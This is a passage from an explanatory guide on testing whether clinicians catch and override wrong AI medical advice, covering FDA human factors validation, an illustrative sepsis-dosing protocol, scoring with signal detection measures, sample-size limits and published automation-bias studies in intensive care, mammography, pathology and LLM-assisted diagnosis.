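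FDA also lets manufacturers set aside an error as a "test artifact" if the test's unrealistic conditions caused it. In one of FDA's examples, a participant does not check an expiry date because he does not expect the test to include expired parts. A doctor who misses a wrong dose might similarly say that she didn't expect researchers to show her one. The team should be slow to accept this as an artifact, because doctors on a ward may not expect a wrong dose from a licensed product either.

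### What recent guidance adds

In 2026, Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published a practical guide in the journal *NEJM AI* for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their devices. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), a summary by the lead researchers' university, describes seven risks that existing rules only partly address:

- users misunderstand opaque outputs
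- users trust the system too much or too little
- automation bias
- loss of skill
- stress caused by the technology
- gradual use of the device for purposes beyond its original scope
- errors when the system changes or has several operating modes

The guide makes seven recommendations. According to TU Dresden's summary, manufacturers should define who will use the system, in what context, and which tasks people and the software will each do. They should make results easy to understand, fit the system into existing workflows, train users where necessary and provide a safe fallback if the system fails. After launch, they should watch for misuse and excessive reliance, and tell users about changes. Pilot projects are planned to test the recommendations.

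The division of tasks is the most useful starting point for an override test, because a team can't score a missed override until the manufacturer has said who should catch the error. A session of an hour or two can test for misunderstood outputs, misplaced trust and automation bias, and the team could also plant a change of operating mode. Loss of skill and gradual misuse take much longer to appear, so only monitoring after launch is likely to reveal them.

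Henry and Forton (2026), human factors specialists at a consultancy, come closer to recommending a test of overriding. In *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, they conclude from FDA's draft on AI devices that evaluations should assess whether users recognise when to exclude, override or question an output. A manufacturer probably couldn't assess this without showing users some outputs that should be overridden.

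### A worked protocol for the sepsis adviser

The protocol below is an illustration. The product is imaginary, and the cases and thresholds come from no real study.

The adviser recommends hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, and shows an alert when a patient's doses need review. It does not automatically block unsafe doses. Nurses may start a recommended dose while they wait for the doctor, and a doctor who rejects a dose already running must also have the pump changed.

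The team recruits 15 senior doctors, 15 doctors in training and 15 nurses, which meets the FDA's usual minimum of 15 per group. All work in intensive care, across at least five hospitals, and none has advised the manufacturer. Everyone takes the standard 20-minute course and returns for the test at least a week later.

Five outside specialists review each patient's record without the adviser's output and write down the doses they would accept. The team keeps a planted error only if all five then judge it unsafe. Ten other doctors treat the same patients without the adviser, and the team replaces any planted-error case in which fewer than eight of them recognise the problem.

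Each doctor sees ten simulated patients, which takes about 70 minutes. The adviser is right in seven cases and wrong in three.

| Cases | What the doctor finds | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary cases | Septic shock, with recommended doses that the specialists accept | Accept the doses |
| One quiet case | The nurse asks for a review of the antibiotics; the patient is stable and there is no alert | Review the antibiotics and leave the doses alone |
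| One surprising case | The patient has a weak heart; the adviser suggests less fluid and an earlier vasopressor than many doctors would choose, but the specialists accept it | Accept the doses |
| Obvious error | The patient has leaking heart valves and high blood pressure; the nurse has just started a steep vasopressor increase on the adviser's recommendation | Have the pump returned to a safe rate within five minutes |
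| Plausible error | The record omits fluid given in the ambulance; the adviser recommends more, but the patient's lungs crackle and oxygen is falling | Reject the extra fluid |
| Missing alert | The nurse asks for a review of the antibiotics; urine output has fallen and lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, has doubled, but there is no alert | Notice the change and reassess the doses |

The team includes the quiet case so that participants cannot infer from a question about antibiotics that an alert is missing. Every session starts with two ordinary cases. The team presents the cases in three different orders, so that each planted error comes first for five people in every group. Nurses see the same patients, but they decide whether to start each dose or hold it and call the doctor, who is played by an actor.

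The facilitator reads the same introduction to every doctor: "You are covering these beds this morning. The dosing adviser is running. Please look after the patients as you would at work." The doctors receive the product leaflet, which gives the adviser's measured error rate, and the facilitator adds nothing to it. The actor playing the nurse gives any reading the doctor requests and carries out any order. If the doctor asks for an opinion on a dose, the nurse answers, "I'm happy to do whichever you prefer."

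Before the first session, the team writes down what counts as success. For the obvious error, the pump must be back at a safe rate within five minutes. FDA accepts timing as a measure only for tasks the manufacturer has defined in advance as time-critical, so the protocol explains that the drug acts within minutes. Criticising the dose aloud does not count as success, and neither does pressing "reject" while the pump keeps running. Calling a senior colleague counts only if the doctor stops the increase while waiting. If a doctor approves a dose and reverses the decision in time, the team records a close call.

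In the seven cases where the adviser is right, any rejection counts as a needless override. The override counts as a failed critical task only if the doctor's final dose falls outside the specialists' range.

The manufacturer will change the design and test again if any participant fails a critical task because a display or control misled them. It will do the same if more than one person in any group misses the obvious error for any reason, or if more than three miss either of the other two errors. FDA sets no such limits, so the manufacturer has to justify its own by the harm each error could cause.

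The interview follows the tenth patient. It begins with "How did the morning go?" and covers the three planted errors and two of the other cases, whether or not the participant made a mistake. Two researchers separately classify the cause of each failure, using the interview, the video and the software log, and then settle any disagreements. Before participants leave, the interviewer tells them which outputs the team had altered, so that nobody goes back to work with a false idea of how often the adviser is wrong. The interviewer also asks them not to tell colleagues until the study is over.

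## Scoring the results and choosing the number of participants

After defining an override, a study team can sort each decision by whether the AI was right and whether the clinician accepted its output. Festor and colleagues gave 38 doctors six recommendations each, and the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

| | Doctor would let the dose run | Doctor would stop the dose | Total |
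|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (unsafe dose) | 13 missed overrides | 63 correct overrides | 76 |
| AI right (safe dose) | 108 correct acceptances | 44 needless overrides | 152 |
| Total | 121 | 107 | 228 |

The overall override rate is 107 out of 228, or 47%. Doctors who tossed a coin each time would have had nearly the same rate, so this figure can't show whether anyone recognised the bad advice.

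Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether doctors catch unsafe recommendations. The doctors made the right choice in 171 of 228 cases, or 75%. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would miss every unsafe dose, yet would score 67% in this test and 98% on a ward where only 2% of recommendations are unsafe. Doctors who stopped safe and unsafe doses at the rates in the study would score about 71% on that ward.

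An overall score can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate choices by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong.

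The team also has to score both rows of the table by the same rule. In the study by Festor and colleagues, the 83% rises to 92% if doctors who asked for a senior opinion count as having caught the error. This rule is reasonable because a senior colleague would probably reject an extreme dose. But doctors also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the same rule would raise the figure for safe doses from 29% to between 36% and 65%. The study's abstract compares 92% with 29%, which makes the doctors look better at distinguishing unsafe from safe doses than they would if either rule were applied to both rows.

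### Separating ability from caution

A doctor can catch many errors by being good at recognising them or by stopping a lot of doses. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong.

Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the doctor some impression of how wrong it is. Unsafe doses usually give a stronger impression than safe ones, but the two overlap, because some unsafe doses look plausible and some safe ones look odd. The doctor stops a dose when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions from safe and unsafe doses form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the peaks, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the doctor can tell safe doses from unsafe ones. The position of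 the threshold is the response criterion, c.

The team can calculate both from two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that they override. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas as:

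d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the intensive care doctors, z(83%) is 0.95 and z(29%) is −0.55, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −0.2. A d′ of zero would mean the doctors stopped safe and unsafe doses equally often. A criterion of zero would mean they missed unsafe doses at the same rate as they stopped safe ones. The slightly negative criterion means they leaned towards stopping doses.

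Another group of doctors with the same d′ of 1.5 but a criterion of +0.5 would stop 60% of unsafe doses and 11% of safe ones. They would miss far more errors than the doctors in the study, although they are just as good at telling safe doses from unsafe ones. Better information about the patient might raise d′, whereas an instruction to be more careful might only move the criterion, adding needless overrides along with the correct ones.

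Benk and Miller found that the design of an AI system can move the criterion without changing accuracy. In their experiment, 290 members of the public judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants with an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those without AI, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. The criterion here describes readiness to say that the theme is present, not readiness to override the AI, so a team that uses these measures has to state what it counts as a hit.

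People can also have a high hit rate but discriminate poorly between wrong and correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy and spotting false news. When advice contradicted people's first answer, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong, close to the 83% in the sepsis study, but also 66% of the time if it was correct. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, compared with 1.5 in the sepsis study. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, while the sepsis figures cover every case.

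The formula doesn't give a finite d′ if everyone catches the error, because z(100%) is infinite. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did when measuring whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. Fifteen hits out of 15 then become 97%, with a z of 1.86, and 30 out of 30 become 98%, with a z of 2.14. The larger group gets a higher d′ even though both groups caught every error, so the team should publish the counts as well.

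### From the test to a thousand recommendations

In the sepsis study, one in three recommendations was unsafe. Suppose instead that a hospital's AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them unsafe, and that the hospital's doctors stop doses at the same rates as in the study.

| | Let run | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Safe doses | 696 | 284 | 980 |

Only about one override in 18 would be justified. The 284 needless overrides might do little harm if the doctors then prescribed other acceptable doses. Festor and colleagues found that doctors' initial doses for the same patient varied widely, so some of these overrides could reflect ordinary differences in practice. The needless overrides would still take time and cancel much of any benefit from the adviser.

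The calculation assumes that the rates of 83% and 29% carry over to a ward where errors are much rarer, but there is good reason to doubt this. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. A doctor who learns that the adviser is nearly always right has reason to demand stronger evidence before stopping a dose. If that moved the criterion to +0.5 and left d′ unchanged, the doctors would catch 12 of the 20 unsafe doses and make about 100 needless overrides. If they also monitored less carefully, d′ could fall too.

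The study's extreme doses may also have inflated the 83%, so the figure of three missed errors is better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

### How far the advice moved the dose

A doctor doesn't have to accept or reject a dose outright, because she can move part of the way towards it. The weight of advice measures how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

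Suppose a doctor first chooses to give noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The adviser recommends 0.30, and she settles on 0.15. She has moved 0.05 of the 0.20 between her first choice and the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full.

The weight of advice does not measure whether the change in dose was dangerous. If the adviser had recommended 0.90 and the doctor had given it the same weight, her final dose would have been 0.30, three times what she first intended. In the sepsis study, the weight did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but the doctors were far more likely to say they would stop the unsafe ones, which a team reporting only the weight would have missed.

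The measure also becomes unstable when the doctor's first dose is close to the advised one. If she starts at 0.10, the adviser recommends 0.11 and she ends at 0.13, the weight is 3. If her first dose equals the advised dose, the formula divides by zero. The team also can't tell from the weight why she changed the dose, since she may have reconsidered for reasons unrelated to the advice. The team should therefore also report the doses themselves and how many final doses fell outside the range its experts accept.

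### Whether the AI changed the doctor's mind

*Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that recording people's first answers helps to distinguish those who were persuaded by wrong advice from those who would have been wrong without it.

Suppose 100 doctors decide whether each of two patients needs more vasopressor, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The AI is wrong about patient A and right about patient B. The numbers below are invented.

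| Patient | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Doctors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Wrong | Right | 56 | Resisted wrong advice |
| A | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 14 | Changed from right to wrong |
| A | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 27 | Agreed with the AI from the start |
| A | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Corrected their own mistake |
| B | Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Accepted a correction |
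| B | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 24 | Rejected a correction |
| B | Right | Right | Right | 59 | Agreed with the AI from the start |
| B | Right | Right | Wrong | 1 | Abandoned a right answer |

For patient A, 41 doctors end up agreeing with the AI's wrong advice, but only 14 of them changed from a right answer to a wrong one. All 41 are missed overrides, because in each case the patient would get the wrong treatment. The team should use the 41 if the manufacturer relies on doctors to stop wrong advice, and the 14 to work out how much harm the advice adds.

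The other 27 are harder to interpret. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Some of these doctors might have reconsidered if the AI had not confirmed their view. A comparison group that takes a second look without the AI would show how many people correct themselves on their own.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, that use only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict:

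- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer, here 56 out of 70, or 80%.
- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the right answer, here 16 out of 40, or 40%.

A team needs to score both how often people accept corrections and how often they hold on to a right answer, because a change in the product can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept corrections than explanations based only on features of the case did. But people who saw examples were also less likely to hold on to a right answer than people who saw no explanation.

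*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses some simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which is 116 out of 200 (58%) in the example. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people moved to the AI's answer, here 30 out of 110 (27%). Neither depends on whether the AI was right. Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of those 110 decisions that ended up right, here 72 (65%). It does depend on whether the AI was right, but it combines resisting bad advice with accepting good advice.

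Published values of these measures are a weak benchmark for medical products. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices rather than people with expertise in the task or in AI. Studies also define "over-reliance" differently. Some count any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice (41 doctors in the example), and others count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one (14 doctors).

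If a validation test doesn't ask doctors for an answer before they see the AI's, the team can still estimate the AI's overall effect by adding a comparison group that works without it. If 30% of doctors choose the wrong treatment for patient A without the AI and 41% do so with it, the AI has raised the error rate by an estimated 11 percentage points. However, the team would not know which doctors changed their minds.

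### What a small sample can show

Even if all 15 doctors in a validation test reject the unsafe dose, the true rate of missed overrides could be well above zero. If 10% of all such doctors would miss the error, the chance that 15 randomly chosen doctors all catch it is 0.9^15, or about 21%. The test would therefore have about a 79% chance of including at least one doctor who misses it.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If about 18% of doctors would miss the error, a run of 15 successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring. After such a run, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of doctors would miss the error. To get the limit below 5%, the team needs 59 doctors with no failures, or 93 with one failure.

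| Participants, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 2% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 10% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% | 45% |
| 59 | just under 5% | over 99% | 70% |
| 299 | just under 1% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 3 of 15 doctors approve the unsafe dose, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. The worked protocol for the sepsis adviser has a similar weakness. It allows one person in each group to miss the obvious error, as long as no misleading display or control caused the miss. If the true miss rate were 20%, a group of 15 would still have no more than one miss about one time in six.

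Showing each doctor more errors does not solve the problem. Suppose 15 doctors each see ten unsafe doses, and three of them approve all ten because they trust the adviser. If the team treats the resulting 30 failures in 150 decisions as independent, it will calculate an interval of about 14% to 26%. But the team has tested only 15 people, so the interval of 4% to 48% is the appropriate one.

Festor and colleagues give an interval of 75% to 91% for the share of unsafe recommendations stopped, based on 76 decisions, two from each doctor. If every doctor had responded to both unsafe doses in the same way, the study would have had only 38 independent results, and the interval would have been about 71% to 95%. Real doctors are rarely so consistent, so the right width usually lies between the two. Benk and Miller used mixed-effects models, which allow for some participants being consistently more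 cautious or more accurate than others.

Testing more doctors also cannot make up for using a narrow range of errors, because 59 doctors who all catch a tenfold overdose may still miss a subtler error.

### Where the number 15 comes from

The common rule of testing with five people grew out of research on finding faults in software. According to Human Factors International, a 1993 analysis by Nielsen and Landauer found that each user had, on average, a 31% chance of encountering a given usability problem. At that rate, five users would find about 85% of the problems.

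Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) checked this rule by testing 60 users and then drawing random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. FDA reproduces the results for larger groups in its human factors guidance. Groups of 15 found at least 90% of the problems and 97% on average, while groups of 30 found 99% on average. FDA concluded that 15 was a practical minimum, since doubling the group to 30 added little.

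FDA was already advising at least 15 participants in 2009, according to Citeline's *Human Factors*. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that IEC 62366-2, a companion document to the international usability standard, also says 15 per user group is likely to be enough for validation. A National Academies presentation suggests 15 to 25. Research Collective lists no change to the sample size advice in FDA's August 2026 revision.

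Faulkner's percentages are the share of different problems in one piece of software that a group found. They do not show how often each problem would occur, or that 15 people would find the same share in another product. FDA acknowledges that such estimates assume every participant has the same fixed, known chance of encountering a problem, and that real tests do not meet these assumptions. It adds that subtle problems and highly skilled users call for larger samples. Both apply to a test that shows experienced intensive care doctors a plausible dosing error.

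*Reviewing and extending the five user assumption* proposes that teams estimate the chance of discovering problems as the test goes on, and use that estimate to decide whether they have enough participants. If the last few participants keep revealing new reasons for accepting wrong doses, the team would have grounds to continue past 15.

### When the safety case needs a rate

A small test is a sensible way to find design faults, because one doctor's mistake can be enough to expose a misleading control. Intensive care doctors are hard to recruit, and a manufacturer with access to 45 of them may learn more from three rounds of 15, with improvements between rounds, than from one large test of a flawed design. A very precise rate might not be worth the expense, because it would only describe doctors in a simulation with planted errors.

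The argument for small tests is weaker when doctors miss an error for reasons that the design can't remove. Suppose the manufacturer claims that no more than 1 recommendation in 1,000 will lead to a patient receiving an unsafe dose. If 2% of the adviser's recommendations are unsafe, doctors can miss at most 5% of them for the claim to hold. A test in which all 15 doctors catch the error can't support that claim, because the true miss rate could still be 18%, which would mean almost 4 unsafe doses per 1,000 recommendations. The manufacturer would need to test at least 59 doctors without a single failure, using errors as varied and as hard to spot as those that occur in actual use.

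The manufacturer could also make the claim less dependent on doctors. If the pump itself blocks unsafe doses, engineers can test the block thousands of times, and the doctor becomes a second safeguard. If a block isn't possible, the manufacturer could supplement the simulation with a larger study using written cases to estimate how often doctors recognise the errors. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 critical care physicians for their sepsis experiment, so samples of this size are feasible.

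## Whether clinicians recognise that the AI is wrong

In Festor and colleagues' simulated intensive care ward, doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses. In a mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of images correctly when the AI suggested the wrong category. These figures can't be compared directly because the two studies used different kinds of error, gave clinicians different evidence to check the advice against, and counted different things as success.

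### Extreme doses in intensive care

All 38 doctors had worked in an adult intensive care unit for at least two months, and about half had done so for at least five years. For each of six simulated patients with sepsis, the doctor examined the manikin and the records, then chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline. The doctor also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The AI's doses then appeared on a screen for the first time. The doctor answered the same questions again and said whether they would stop the AI's doses.

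The researchers prepared a safe and an unsafe version of the advice for every patient and varied which one each doctor saw. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, and because of this design, the gap reflects the advice rather than differences between the patients.

The study's higher figure of 92% also counts requests for a senior opinion. It implies that doctors asked for one in about seven of the 13 cases where they would have let an unsafe dose run. These requests suggest doubt, since the share of cases in which doctors wanted a senior opinion rose from 40% before they saw any advice to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, but did not rise after a safe one. However, a request protects the patient only if the senior colleague answers before the drug does harm, so 83% is the better measure of what these doctors would have caught alone.

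The advice also affected the doses doctors chose themselves, which they changed in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. They changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For a patient on 0.10, 0.08 is a large change. They changed fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour) than after safe advice (80). The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so many of them probably knew they were unsure.

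The extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, and so may the absence of time pressure. But some doctors may have missed unsafe doses because they weren't sure what a normal hourly dose was, since intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. On balance, the same doctors would probably stop fewer than 83% of unsafe doses on a busy ward with subtler errors, but the study can't show how many fewer.

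### Wrong categories in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks that guides the patient's follow-up. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

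| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the risk of cancer, which in practice could lead to needless further tests.

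The fall from 80% to 20% compares accuracy with right suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated 80% correctly, the whole fall was harm from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

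A 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham included the baseline that the earlier experiment lacked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the product missed. On those 14, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These misses were errors of omission, because the readers had no wrong mark to reject.

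The same readers coped better with false marks. Of the cases where the product marked something harmless, they correctly left 39% alone with AI and 21% without it. In one normal mammogram, the product gave two areas a suspicion score of 35% and another 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that image without AI, but two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. All ten read without AI first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from other changes over the six weeks. With only ten readers, the estimates are also rough.

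A larger simulated study supports the finding that clinicians can do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that 223 healthcare professionals diagnosed significantly less accurately with incorrect AI recommendations than at baseline.

### How many wrong answers the AI caused

Two pathology studies from 2026 also recorded what each expert decided without AI, so they can estimate how many errors the AI caused.

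In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the 560 AI-supported estimates changed from right to wrong after inaccurate advice. Earlier research summarised in the paper found rates of 6% to 11% for such changes in other medical fields.

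Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Across the study, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under the time limit. This probably explains the larger errors, since moving further towards a badly wrong prediction takes the final estimate further from the truth. A test that counts only how many participants went wrong would miss this effect, which could turn a slightly excessive drug dose into a dangerous one.

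The 7% may overstate the AI's effect, because people who repeat an estimate two weeks later sometimes change their answer without any advice. But it is a share of all the AI-supported estimates, including those where the AI was right. The share that changed must be higher among estimates where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model that analyses images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, in random order and with a four-week break between the two readings. None of the model's errors were planted. The pathologists' accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

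The model showed a wrong prediction in only 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120, agreed with the wrong prediction in 93, and gave a different wrong diagnosis in one. In 81 of the 93 readings where they agreed, they had already been wrong without AI. In the other 12, they had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The pathologists therefore agreed with the wrong prediction in 77.5% of the 120 readings, but changed from right to wrong in only 10%.

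| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong, how often did the final diagnosis match it? | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| When the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone, how often did the pathologist adopt the AI's diagnosis? | 12 of at most 39 | at least 31% |
| When the AI was wrong, how often did it turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one? | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Among all AI-assisted diagnoses, how often did this happen? | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

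The figure of 39 is an upper limit. It is correct only if every pathologist who resisted the wrong prediction, and the one who made a different error, had been right when working alone.

The 78% is the relevant figure for a hospital that relies on pathologists to stop the model's errors. The 0.2% is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong on these cases. The 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* also depends on how often the AI was wrong. That AI must have been wrong in at least 7% of estimates, three times as often as the lung model, so the 7% doesn't show that the study's participants were about 30 times as easily misled.

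The trial allows a rough check on whether the 12 changes were ordinary inconsistency between two readings. Another 20 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, and the AI's prediction was right in at least 19 of those. That is under 1% of the cases in which both the pathologist and the AI had been right, compared with at least 31% of those in which the pathologist had been right and the AI wrong. The comparison isn't randomised, because the AI's errors fell on cases that pathologists also found hard, and on which they may change their minds more often. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the wrong predictions caused many of the changes.

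All this evidence comes from very few cases. Each pathologist saw the same cases, so the 120 wrong predictions were probably 15 predictions, each seen by eight people. A different 15 errors might have given quite different rates.

### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors now also consult large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which give advice in fluent prose. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomised trial of what happens when that advice contains deliberate errors. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

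The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

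Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points.

These differences understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the scores cover all six cases and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for the overall score and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the wrong advice probably lowered the scores of doctors who read it by even more.

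Like the mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from errors harming the other group. The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of training in AI can still be misled, but it doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course.

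A second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 doctors with AI training. Three of the six recommendations were again deliberately wrong, but this time every doctor received them, so the trial doesn't show how much the errors lowered the doctors' scores. One group also saw cues about how far to trust the advice, and scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

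At the other extreme, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no harm. Doctors diagnosed cases before and after receiving a language model's help, giving 1,680 pairs of answers. They corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and didn't abandon any of the 808 that had been right. This is reassuring about the overall effect of the help, but it is weak evidence that doctors resist wrong advice, because the 808 aren't limited to cases in which the model disagreed with the doctor's correct diagnosis.

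### Why the results range so widely

The strongest evidence here comes from comparisons within a single study. Festor and colleagues varied the advice for the same patients, and Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to error-free or partly wrong advice. The contrast between intensive care and mammography comes only from comparing different studies, so the explanations for it are plausible but unproven.

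The size of the error probably affects whether clinicians recognise it. An extreme vasopressor dose can look wrong before the doctor has worked out the right one, whereas a BI-RADS category that is one step too high looks like a reasonable opinion. Festor and colleagues didn't test a smaller overdose on the same patients, so their study can't show how quickly the stopping rate would fall as the error became less obvious.

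*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives evidence that wrong advice is harder to resist when it looks well supported. 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if no source supported the model's answer, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. When the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, the physician accepted the correction 34% of the time without a supporting source and 77% of the time with one.

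Physicians were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice when a source supported it. They also seem to have been worse at telling the two apart, since the rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 without a supporting source and 0.35 with one. However, the researchers didn't assign supporting sources at random. Wrong answers that a real source appears to support may be more plausible, and a physician who already likes an answer may judge its source more generously.

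Clinicians also differ in how easily they can check the advice. An intensive care doctor can compare a recommended dose with the blood pressure on the monitor, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested category has to reread the same image, which may be hard for the same reasons that the AI got it wrong. A human check is much weaker when people and software tend to fail on the same cases. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of those where the AI was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in earlier research, users deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify.

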